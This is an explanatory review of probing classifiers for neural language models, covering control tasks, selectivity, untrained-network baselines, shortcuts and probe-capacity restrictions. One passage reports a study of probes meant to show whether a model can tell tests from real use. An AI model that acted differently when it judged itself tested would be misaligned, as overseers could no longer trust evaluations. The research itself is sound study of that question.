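# Control tasks, capacity limits and information-theoretic probes: do they prevent false findings in probing?

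## What is a probe, and how can it mislead?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property of a text from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement. When the classifier does well on text it was not trained on, researchers tend to conclude that the network has learned something about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors and adds that Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision a year later.

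Older language software used features that linguists had designed, such as word classes and syntax trees, so its builders knew what each feature stood for. ELMo and BERT, two 2018 networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, replaced these features with long vectors of numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at the vector for "office" whether the network treats the word as a noun, but a probe offers a way to find out.

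Researchers now apply much the same method to large language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still uses a plain linear probe as one of its baselines. A figure like 94% may reflect a real discovery about the model, or it may be a false finding, meaning a good score from which people draw a wrong conclusion about the model.

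### From sentence to score

Part-of-speech tagging is a common test case. The data often come from the Penn Treebank, which includes Wall Street Journal text where every word has one of 45 tags. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives the example "Soon she was running the office", in which "soon" is an adverb, "she" a pronoun, "was" and "running" two verb forms, "the" a determiner and "office" a singular noun.

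A researcher starts with a network already trained for another job, such as predicting the next word. She feeds it the sentence. At every layer, the network computes a vector for each word, perhaps a thousand numbers long. This vector, h, is the word's representation at that layer. She stores the h for "running" with the correct tag, and does the same for every word in some 40,000 sentences. Then she trains the probe to predict the tag from h alone. The network stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe learns. Finally, she runs the probe on sentences she had set aside and counts how often it picks the right tag.

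The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and so gets one score for each tag, which it turns into probabilities:

p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 for noun, verb and adjective become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The main alternative is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which puts a hidden layer in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the version with one hidden layer, leaving out the added constants, as

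p(tag | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g sets every negative number to zero. With a thousand numbers in h, a thousand hidden units and 45 tags, the linear probe has 45,000 weights and the MLP more than a million. The hidden layer also lets the MLP combine features. If a word were a verb exactly when two of the numbers in h had the same sign, no linear probe could express the rule, but an MLP could.

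The choice of probe can reverse a study's conclusion. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes that predict the final answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, will give to a multiple-choice question. The linear probe is right 31.85% of the time at its best layer, while a probe with an attention mechanism, which can weigh different positions in the text, is right 87.98% of the time. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe would have reported that the model's activations contained little information about the answer.

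Belinkov describes a probing experiment as involving an original model, its training data and its performance on its own task. The experiment also needs a probe and a probing dataset, which pairs inputs with labels for the property. Performance is usually measured as accuracy, and the score depends on all of these components. He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be called high or low without a comparison. Some researchers compare the score with that of guessing the most common label, and others with the score on simpler word vectors or on a network with random weights. Others use upper reference points, either human performance or a system built for the task.

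So the experiment tests something narrower than what most people want to know. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, distinguishes two hypotheses. The interesting one is that the network developed a notion of parts of speech without supervision and encodes it to improve performance on its own task. The testable one is that the representation has features that predict the tag, that a particular family of functions can extract them when trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, and that the result holds on new examples and beats a baseline. The experiment can establish all of this even if the interesting hypothesis is false.

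### Uncertainty in bits

Accuracy records only whether the probe's top guess is right. Several of the remedies for false findings work in bits instead, so the basic quantities of information theory are worth a small example. Take a language with two tags, noun and verb, each covering half of the words. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about the tag Z before seeing anything:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

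The entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely tags, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If nine words in ten were nouns, it would be 0.47 bits, because guessing "noun" would usually be right.

Now let the representation h take just two values, M and N, equally often. Of the words with value M, 90% are nouns; of those with value N, 90% are verbs. Whichever value turns up, the uncertainty that remains is 0.47 bits. That remainder is the conditional entropy H(Z | h), and mutual information is the amount by which knowing h has reduced the uncertainty:

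I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

In practice nobody knows the true percentages. A probe supplies estimates of them, which we can write q, and cross-entropy is the average penalty for relying on those estimates:

cross-entropy = average of −log₂ q(correct tag | h)

Suppose the probe learns the right tag for M and for N but gives it a probability of 80% rather than 90%. Its cross-entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.52 bits. Subtracting this from H(Z) gives 0.48 bits, a slight underestimate of the true 0.53, because on average the cross-entropy can never fall below the conditional entropy. Training normally reduces the cross-entropy, which is why Belinkov can describe training a probe as estimating mutual information. This probe and a perfectly calibrated one both score 90% accuracy, so the difference between them shows only when they are measured in bits.

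### Why a strong enough probe can learn almost anything

Even without an experiment, there is a general reason to distrust high accuracy. Suppose the representation h is lossless, meaning that it keeps everything in the input x. Then some function r recovers x from h. Let t be any task, meaning any rule that assigns a label to each input. Applying r and then t to h gives t(r(h)) = t(x), the correct label every time. A probe flexible enough to express that combination, with enough training data to find it, will therefore do as well on h as the best possible system does on the raw text. Hewitt and Liang make this point in their introduction, and much of the later literature tries to deal with it.

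The argument covers only tasks where the input determines the answer. In "I saw her duck", the last word may be a noun or a verb, and no probe can recover the correct tag from the vector h because the sentence doesn't determine it. The network can't supply the missing information either. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the mutual information between the tag and h never exceeds that between the tag and the text from which the network computed h. The argument also describes a limit, which real probes approach to different degrees because they have finite size and finite data.

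Still, it shows the problem with simply looking for the strongest possible probe. Every lossless representation would get the same score as the unprocessed text. Stanford NLP compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to classify images.

### Four kinds of false finding

High probe accuracy can mislead in four main ways. The probe may have learned the task on its own from word identity. A probe trained on an untrained network's representations may be nearly as accurate. The data may contain a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label but is not the property under study. Or the model may encode the property without using it. These problems can occur together, but they require different checks.

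A probe can learn from word identity because words repeat. Linguists distinguish word types from word tokens. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens, or occurrences, but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. The sentences in a test set are new, but most of their word types also appear in the training data. A probe that can identify the word from h can therefore memorise a tag for each type, and testing on new sentences will not reveal this. Zhang and Bowman tagged 89.9% of words correctly without a network, by giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

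The problem is worse when the probe mixes memorised words with real structure. Stanford NLP gives a toy example with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose representations have only two symbols and do not distinguish R from S. A probe that receives only the symbols cannot separate the two classes, and its errors reveal the missing distinction. If the word's identity also leaks into the representation, the probe learns which words are R and which are S. Its errors then disappear, which hides the fact that the network never made the distinction. In an experiment, a probe with this problem would do about as well on meaningless labels as on real ones. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for this by giving each word type a fixed random label.

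Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is meant to show what training contributed. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, on translation, language modelling and two other objectives, and left one set of LSTMs at its random starting weights. They then trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units on each network's frozen vectors, first with all of the tagging data, then with 10% and 1% of the sentences. The best of the trained networks was always a bidirectional language model, which combines a model that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word.

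| Probe's training data | Untrained network | Best trained network | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

The figures are part-of-speech accuracies, and those for the untrained network come from its first LSTM layer. With all the data, the untrained network is 3.2 points behind the best trained network and achieves more than half of that network's gain over the word-by-word baseline. The 3.2 points still matter, since they reduce the error rate from 6.2% to 3.0%. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20.3 points and the untrained network falls below the baseline. The networks and the type of probe are the same in both rows, yet someone who ran only one of them could conclude either that training the network barely matters for parts of speech or that it matters enormously, depending on the amount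 of data used.

Zhang and Bowman attribute this to memorisation. An untrained LSTM mixes information from the words of a sentence without discarding much, so a probe with plenty of data can learn which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. With about 400 sentences, the probe sees too few combinations. To test this explanation, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. This shows that the untrained vectors contain information about neighbouring words, but not that the tagging probe used it. In supertagging, a harder task with 1,327 possible tags that describe how a word combines with its surroundings, the untrained network reached 85.4% with all the data, against 71.6% for the word-by-word baseline. It could hardly have gained those 14 points without information about the context.

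Later work found the same thing in better-known models. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, an MLP probe scored 97.0% on the second layer of ELMo and 97.1% on an untrained LSTM that ran over ELMo's own word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of itself. For parts of speech, only the middle layers score clearly higher than the random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, no layer does, although every layer easily beats guessing. Those probes were linear, so using a simple probe did not remove the problem. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so the result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack it.

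*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between decodable and emergent information. Information is decodable if a linear probe can extract it from the frozen model. Showing that it emerged from pre-training requires, among other evidence, that the probe perform better on the trained model than on a random network of the same architecture. Many older probing papers showed only that information was decodable, but wrote as if they had shown that it emerged from pre-training.

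Shortcuts are a fault in the probing data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examines probes that seem to show that a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. These probes are trained to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, and they are nearly perfect on prompts of that sort. But benchmark questions also differ in format, with rigid templates and lettered options. When Devbunova had another model rewrite users' messages in that format, the probe, on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test item in conversational form. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect.

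A probe that relies on a shortcut thus scores well on new data of the same sort, but its score collapses once somebody breaks the link between the feature and the label. When Devbunova retrained the probe on data in which format and purpose varied independently, the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. That is encouraging, but the retrained probe had seen prompts from all four sources in training, so it may have picked up some other mark of where they came from. The study also covers only one model. If the suspected shortcut is vocabulary, an easier check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only word counts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains probes on pairs of sentences that differ in moral content, and for one of its datasets requires them to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that sees only weighted word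 counts.

A property can pass all of these checks and still play no part in what the model does. Researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning, and the procedure doesn't involve the network's own output. To test whether the model uses a property, they have to intervene, for example by erasing the property from the representation and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, and the erasure was thorough, the model was probably not relying on the property. Belinkov reports two 2021 studies that support this concern. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so the property was no help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the representations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's vectors, and found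 that removing a property with a high probing score did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words.

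## Can random labels reveal what the probe learned by itself?

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. A control task keeps the sentences, the frozen representations and the set of labels from the real task, but assigns each word a random label, which the network cannot have learned.

### One random label per word

To build the control for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang go through the vocabulary and draw one of the 45 tags for each word type. A tag that is common in the real data is also more likely to come up in the draw. The word then keeps its tag everywhere. If "cat" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, the correct answer for "cat" is "past-tense verb" in every sentence, in both the training and the test data. With C(v) for the label that word type v has drawn, and xᵢ for the i-th word of a sentence, the correct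 answer is

yᵢ = C(xᵢ)

The researcher trains one probe on the real tags and another of the same kind on the random ones. The difference between their test scores is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Because each word's label is drawn independently, the label for "cat" gives no hint about the label for "dog", and the probe has to learn every word separately. But each word keeps its label, so whatever the probe memorises in training still works on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who drew a new random label for every example. Training on such labels shows how much a network can memorise, but nobody could predict the labels for new data, so they give no useful test score.

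The best possible score on the control depends on how many of the test words also appear in training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe the best strategy, which is to look up the label of any word seen in training and guess the most common label for the rest. If a share u of the test words is new, and the most common label is right for a share m of those, this strategy has an accuracy of

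1 − u(1 − m)

If 3% of the words are new and the most common label covers 13% of those, the ceiling would be 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4%. To get near it, a probe must identify the word from the vector h and map it to the label learned for that word. Only the probe can supply the label, but the information that identifies the word must come from the representation.

Random labels have to be constructed differently when the task has no fixed list of labels. In dependency parsing, every word in a sentence except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "The cat saw the dog", the root is "saw", "cat" and "dog" attach to it, and each "the" attaches to the noun that follows. The probe predicts the position of the head. A random label such as "position 9" would make no sense in a sentence of five words, so Hewitt and Liang draw one of three behaviours for each word type, with equal probability: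 attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. If they draw "last" for "the", both occurrences of "the" in the example attach to "dog". If they draw "itself" for "cat", the correct answer for "cat" is position 2. The probe has less to memorise here, one of three behaviours per word instead of one of 45 tags, so comparing selectivity figures between the two tasks would be unwise.

### What the control showed on ELMo

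Hewitt and Liang first tested the probes on ELMo's first layer with settings common at the time (1,000 hidden units in the MLPs and no regularisation). For dependency edges, a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. It scores each possible head by multiplying the head's vector, a learned matrix and the vector of the word that needs a head. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

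| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point, but it also gets almost 93% of the random labels right. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain may come from the MLP's greater capacity, not from anything in ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on random labels is far above what guessing would achieve.

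Selectivity doesn't separate what ELMo contributed to a probe's accuracy from what the probe learned by itself, so the linear probe's 26.0 can't be read as ELMo's share. Zhang and Bowman's baseline, which memorises each word's most frequent tag, gets only about 90% of words right. The remaining cases need context, which plays no part in a control task. The MLP's 97.3% therefore can't come only from memorising words, however well it does on random labels.

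For dependency edges, the bilinear probe is more selective than the MLPs but 3.3 to 4.9 points less accurate. Hewitt and Liang take this gap to mean that ELMo holds some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract. With dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the input during training, the bilinear probe's selectivity rises to 16.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the default figure, but its table lists it under dropout.) The next section compares dropout with other ways to restrict a probe.

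Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare ELMo's two layers with each other and with the untrained LSTM. Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes did better on layer 1, which seemed to suggest that layer 1 represented parts of speech better.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
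| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. A probe could then gain a little accuracy by memorising words, even if layer 1 represents parts of speech no better than layer 2. They explain the untrained LSTM's high accuracy in the same way. They argue that probes on layer 2 must be using something that ELMo learned, since these probes are about as accurate despite having less access to word identity.

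This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The MLP still gets 88.2% of the random labels right on layer 2, so word identity is harder to read there but still present. The control task also requires finer distinctions between words than real tagging does. A probe that confuses "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" will often give the wrong random label but the right part-of-speech tag, since both are singular proper nouns. Control accuracy can therefore fall because the representation blurs similar words together, even if it keeps everything a tagger needs. Hewitt and Liang also write that layer 2 is more selective throughout, but in their table the bilinear probe for dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

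### Is the control a fair comparison?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines, but they object to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs and propose control functions instead, which a later section covers. One objection is that the control task ignores context. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in other sentences, so a probe needs context to label it correctly. In the control task, "love" has the same label everywhere. The real task and the control therefore differ both in whether the labels are arbitrary and in whether context matters, and selectivity doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

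The dependency results suggest that this matters in practice. On ELMo's first layer, the one-layer MLP finds the correct head for 92.5% of words in the layer comparison, with a selectivity of −1.0. On the untrained LSTM it finds 86.5%, with a selectivity of −9.0. Interpreting a selectivity below zero as a sign that there was nothing to find would ignore a 6-point improvement over an untrained network. The control task is easier than real parsing in at least one way, because a word's behaviour in it never depends on the word's neighbours.

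Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task as well as any method can. This follows from the ceiling that Hewitt and Liang describe. But a probe receives only vectors, not words, so its score still shows how much of the table it reconstructed. The objection is more useful as a reminder that the test is narrow. The control task can't detect the memorised combinations of neighbouring words that Zhang and Bowman suspected, because its labels don't depend on a word's neighbours.

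Their last objection is that choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though memory is part of knowing a language, since nobody works out from a rule that "dog" is a noun. The objection is right about language, but Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network or the probe did the memorising. If ELMo places nouns close together, a probe can learn the pattern from some nouns and apply it to nouns it never saw in training. If the probe has to store each noun separately, ELMo has supplied only the word's identity. The objection is stronger against choosing a probe by selectivity alone, since a probe that memorises poorly may also miss distinctions that the representation does make.

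The two groups explain the same errors differently, and neither tested its explanation. Hewitt and Liang examined the errors of ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns. But in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." they often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though it is singular in the treebank. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combines two features, one for plural endings and one for names, into a distinction that ELMo doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so the way to fix such errors is to use a better probe, not a more selective one.

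### A probe that fails one test and passes another

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which the control task and the untrained-network baseline lead to opposite conclusions. They use the language model GPT-2 in place of a separate classifier. GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and must output a symbol for the correct tag. They keep GPT-2's weights fixed and train only a prefix, which for this task consists of 200 vectors placed in front of the text as if they were extra words.

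They compared prompting against a linear probe and an MLP, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table shows accuracies in per cent, with selectivity on the trained network in the last column.

| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, random | Control, trained | Control, random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 |
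| Linear | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 |

On the random network, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58%, while the MLP gets nearly half of the tags right. By this test, prompting learns the least by itself. But the control task ranks it worst of the three methods, because it gets 74.48% of the random labels right with the trained network. Li and colleagues blame the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. All three methods did much worse on the control task with the random network than with the trained one, and prompting almost completely failed, so control accuracy also depends on the network.

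So control accuracy depends on the representation, as the comparison of ELMo's layers implied. This doesn't show that prompting learns little by itself. A prefix works by changing how GPT-2 processes the text, and a network with random weights may do little processing that the prefix can use. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random network hinders learning. With the trained network, the prefix learned to give about three words in four their correct arbitrary labels. That is memorisation during the probing experiment, which a control task is supposed to detect, and a researcher who had tested only the random network would have missed it.

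### Context for a score

These objections are most damaging if selectivity is meant to decide whether a model encodes a property. Hewitt and Liang have the more modest aim of putting an accuracy figure in context, so that a reader who sees 97.3% also learns that the same kind of probe gets 92.8% on random labels. Similarly, the Stanford NLP blog post describes the selectivity figures for ELMo's layers as consistent with the explanation from word identity, but not as confirmation of it.

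Some later work draws stronger conclusions from selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. It also describes a control task as one with random labels on the inputs, but leaves out the requirement that a word keep the same label throughout. Without that requirement, memorising the labels would not help the probe on new text.

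Low selectivity can be a good reason to withhold a claim. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that steer language models towards simple tasks, such as naming the colour of an object, and uses MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units to look for the answer in the models' activations. For object colour in one Llama model, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% on the control. The real and control scores were about equal in all six models tested, so the study rejected what would otherwise have looked like a success. For another task, naming the category a thing belongs to, the probe scored at least 93% on real labels and at most 20% on the control in two Gemma models. A null result like the one for colour means that the score is not evidence of the property, though the property may still be present.

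*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure how well a linear probe can read a concept, and tracks it across 19 checkpoints in the training of two Pythia language models. The finding of Li and colleagues complicates this use, since selectivity can rise during training either because the probe gets better at the real task or because word identity becomes harder to read. Wang and colleagues also compare selectivity with the raw scores, which helps to distinguish these two explanations.

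### When the property does not belong to single words

Hewitt and Liang's control task relies on words that recur, but many properties belong to a whole sentence or news article, which may occur only once. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, met this problem when they probed seven models in six languages. For parts of speech they could use the standard control, and selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo. They judged that the control didn't apply to the topics of news articles. Its use for names of people and places was doubtful, since a name can span several words and it isn't obvious how to extend the random labels to it. For both topics and names, they used networks with random weights as baselines instead. This was useful because some layers of the trained models scored below an untrained LSTM on news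 topics in Luganda.

Giving each larger item its own random label doesn't show how much a probe can memorise if the test items are new to it. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns a fixed random letter from A to D to each multiple-choice question and reports a selectivity above 25% for probes that read the answer at one position. If the test questions are new to the probe, the letters it memorised in training can't help it, and its accuracy on the control will stay near the 25% expected by chance. A large gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control therefore doesn't rule out that the probe learned the task by itself.

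Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, train linear probes to read from a language model how often a given letter occurs in a word. They omit the control task because no word appears in both the training and the test data, so a memorised count can't help with the test. This argument holds for whole words but is less secure for parts of words. Language models split long words into pieces, and a training word can share a piece with a test word, as "distribution" and "contribution" might. Datta and colleagues answer that the full combination of pieces doesn't recur, but a probe could still learn a count for one piece and use it on the test words. They also ran a version in which no piece appears in both sets, which avoids this problem.

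Wang and colleagues separate training from test data in the same way when they probe for the statistics of two- and three-word sequences, but they keep the control. They acknowledge that memorising sequences doesn't help a control probe in this setting. Subtracting the control probe's score therefore does little to correct for the probe's capacity.

A more useful control is designed around whatever the probe might be exploiting instead of the property. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, study models that write out their reasoning before answering. They save the vector the model computes at each token of the reasoning. Then they give the model the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replace the vector at the end of that prompt with one of the saved vectors. If the model answers correctly,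 they label the saved vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering. They then use a linear probe to predict the label from the vector alone, for 25 reasoning tasks.

Mehrafarin and Konstas worried more about position than word identity. Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could detect a vector's position and predict the usual success rate there. Their two controls use the fact that positions recur across questions, just as words recur across sentences. The first gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, which stays the same for new questions. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the position and memorizing its label, so it is the direct counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's control. The second shuffles the real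 labels among the vectors at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there is random, so a probe can at most predict that rate.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is chance. These are the averages over the 25 tasks, at one layer of each model:

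| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes pick up some information about position, since they beat chance on random labels that depend only on position. But position explains little of the real score, because the positions' true success rates yield only 0.552 and 0.532. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored just 0.524 on the real labels, which was 0.042 above its score on the shuffled labels and 0.021 below its score on random labels assigned by position.

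Shuffling within positions could also address the complaint about ambiguity. For parts of speech, we would take every occurrence of a word such as "love" and shuffle the real tags among them. "Love" would still be sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, in the same proportions, but the context would no longer show which. On average, a probe could then do no better than give each word its most frequent tag.

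Neither position control shows what distinguishes recovering vectors from failed ones at the same position. Each question has only one vector per position, so the probe has to separate vectors from different questions. It could therefore outperform both controls by detecting easy questions, without using any information about the particular reasoning step. Mehrafarin and Konstas test each probe on questions it hasn't seen, so it can't score well by memorising individual questions, but it could still do so by learning the general signs of an easy one. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, because every question would keep its own success rate.

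Shuffling labels one at a time also destroys their order, which matters when each label depends on the one before. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another. In its parity task, where each label marks a running count as odd or even, probes scored at least 99.97% on the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% on the swapped ones, where guessing from position alone scores 50%. Neither position nor the usual order of the labels can explain a gap that large.

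## How far can a probe be restricted before it misses real structure?

A researcher can weaken a probe to keep it from memorising random labels, but the weaker probe may also fail to detect information that the network encodes, giving a false negative. The risk of this depends largely on how she weakens the probe.

### What each restriction limits

A linear probe can't combine features as an MLP can, which limits the rules it can express. It can still have many weights, 45,000 in the tagging example.

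A researcher can go further and limit the rank of the linear probe's matrix A. She writes it as the product of two thinner matrices,

A = LR

where R turns the thousand numbers in h into ℓ numbers and L turns those into 45 scores. With ℓ = 10, the probe has to pick the tag from ten weighted sums of h, and it has 10,450 weights instead of 45,000. In an MLP, the size of the hidden layer plays the same role. Ten hidden units leave the MLP with 10,450 weights too, down from more than a million.

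Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective without changing the probe's form or size. With less training data or early stopping, the probe can still express the same functions but has less chance to find them. Less data should hurt memorisation most, as Zhang and Bowman's results with untrained networks suggested. Dropout is meant to keep the probe from depending too heavily on any one number.

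Hewitt and Liang tried all of these on ELMo's first layer. They cut the rank or hidden size from 1,000 to between 2 and 100, the training sentences from 39,832 to about 4,000 and then 400, and the training steps from 100,000 to as few as 1,500. For each probe, they picked by hand a setting that combined high accuracy with high selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels. The table shows real-task accuracy in per cent, with selectivity in brackets.

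| Task | Probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Setting picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| Parts of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |

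For tagging, they chose a rank or hidden layer size of 10. (One sentence in the paper gives 45 for the MLP, but the introduction and the table give 10.) Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and almost quadruples selectivity. The small MLP still gets 80.6% of the random labels right, compared with 71.2% for the unrestricted linear probe, which has over four times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise.

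Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. This may be because each word in a control task keeps its random label in the test set. Memorising the labels therefore improves test accuracy too, so a method that only discourages overfitting wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Early stopping also did little for tagging, though it made the dependency MLPs more selective.

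Training on fewer sentences worked for tagging but significantly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. A researcher who trained a dependency probe on 400 sentences might wrongly conclude that ELMo doesn't encode structure that the probe had too little data to learn. Weight decay reduces accuracy less but raises the same problem. With it, the dependency MLP gains 6.9 points of selectivity and loses 1.8 points of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show whether those 1.8 points came from memorised words or from syntax that ELMo encodes.

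Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes are needlessly large. They found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, even without tuning. But they accept that a researcher may need a restricted MLP to extract syntax that a bilinear probe can't.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose training many probes of different complexity on each representation and comparing the whole range of results, instead of choosing a single restriction. They argue that researchers who care only about accuracy will end up back with the probe that is strong enough to learn any task. But if researchers care only about simplicity, the best representation will be one that merely identifies the word, because a very simple probe can't use much else.

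A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 80%, 90% and 85%. The probe with 85% accuracy is out, because the one with 90% is also simpler. The remaining two form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, called the hypervolume, sums it up in one number:

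0.3 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.69

A representation gets a large hypervolume if simple probes already do well on it.

The result depends on what counts as complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues use four measures. Two apply to linear probes and rely on the singular values of the probe's matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 5. Shrinking the 1 to 0.1 lowers the norm to 4.1 but leaves the rank at 2. To vary the norm, they add it to the training loss with a weight λ:

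loss = −Σ log p(correct tag | h) + λ‖W‖∗

where W is the probe's matrix and ‖W‖∗ its nuclear norm.

The other two measures work for any probe. For the first, they shuffle the labels among all the words in the training data, train the probe on the result, and record how many of these meaningless labels it gets right on the same data. As in the 2017 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, a word can get a different label each time it occurs. For the second, they shuffle the words as well, to see whether the probe was using the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels.

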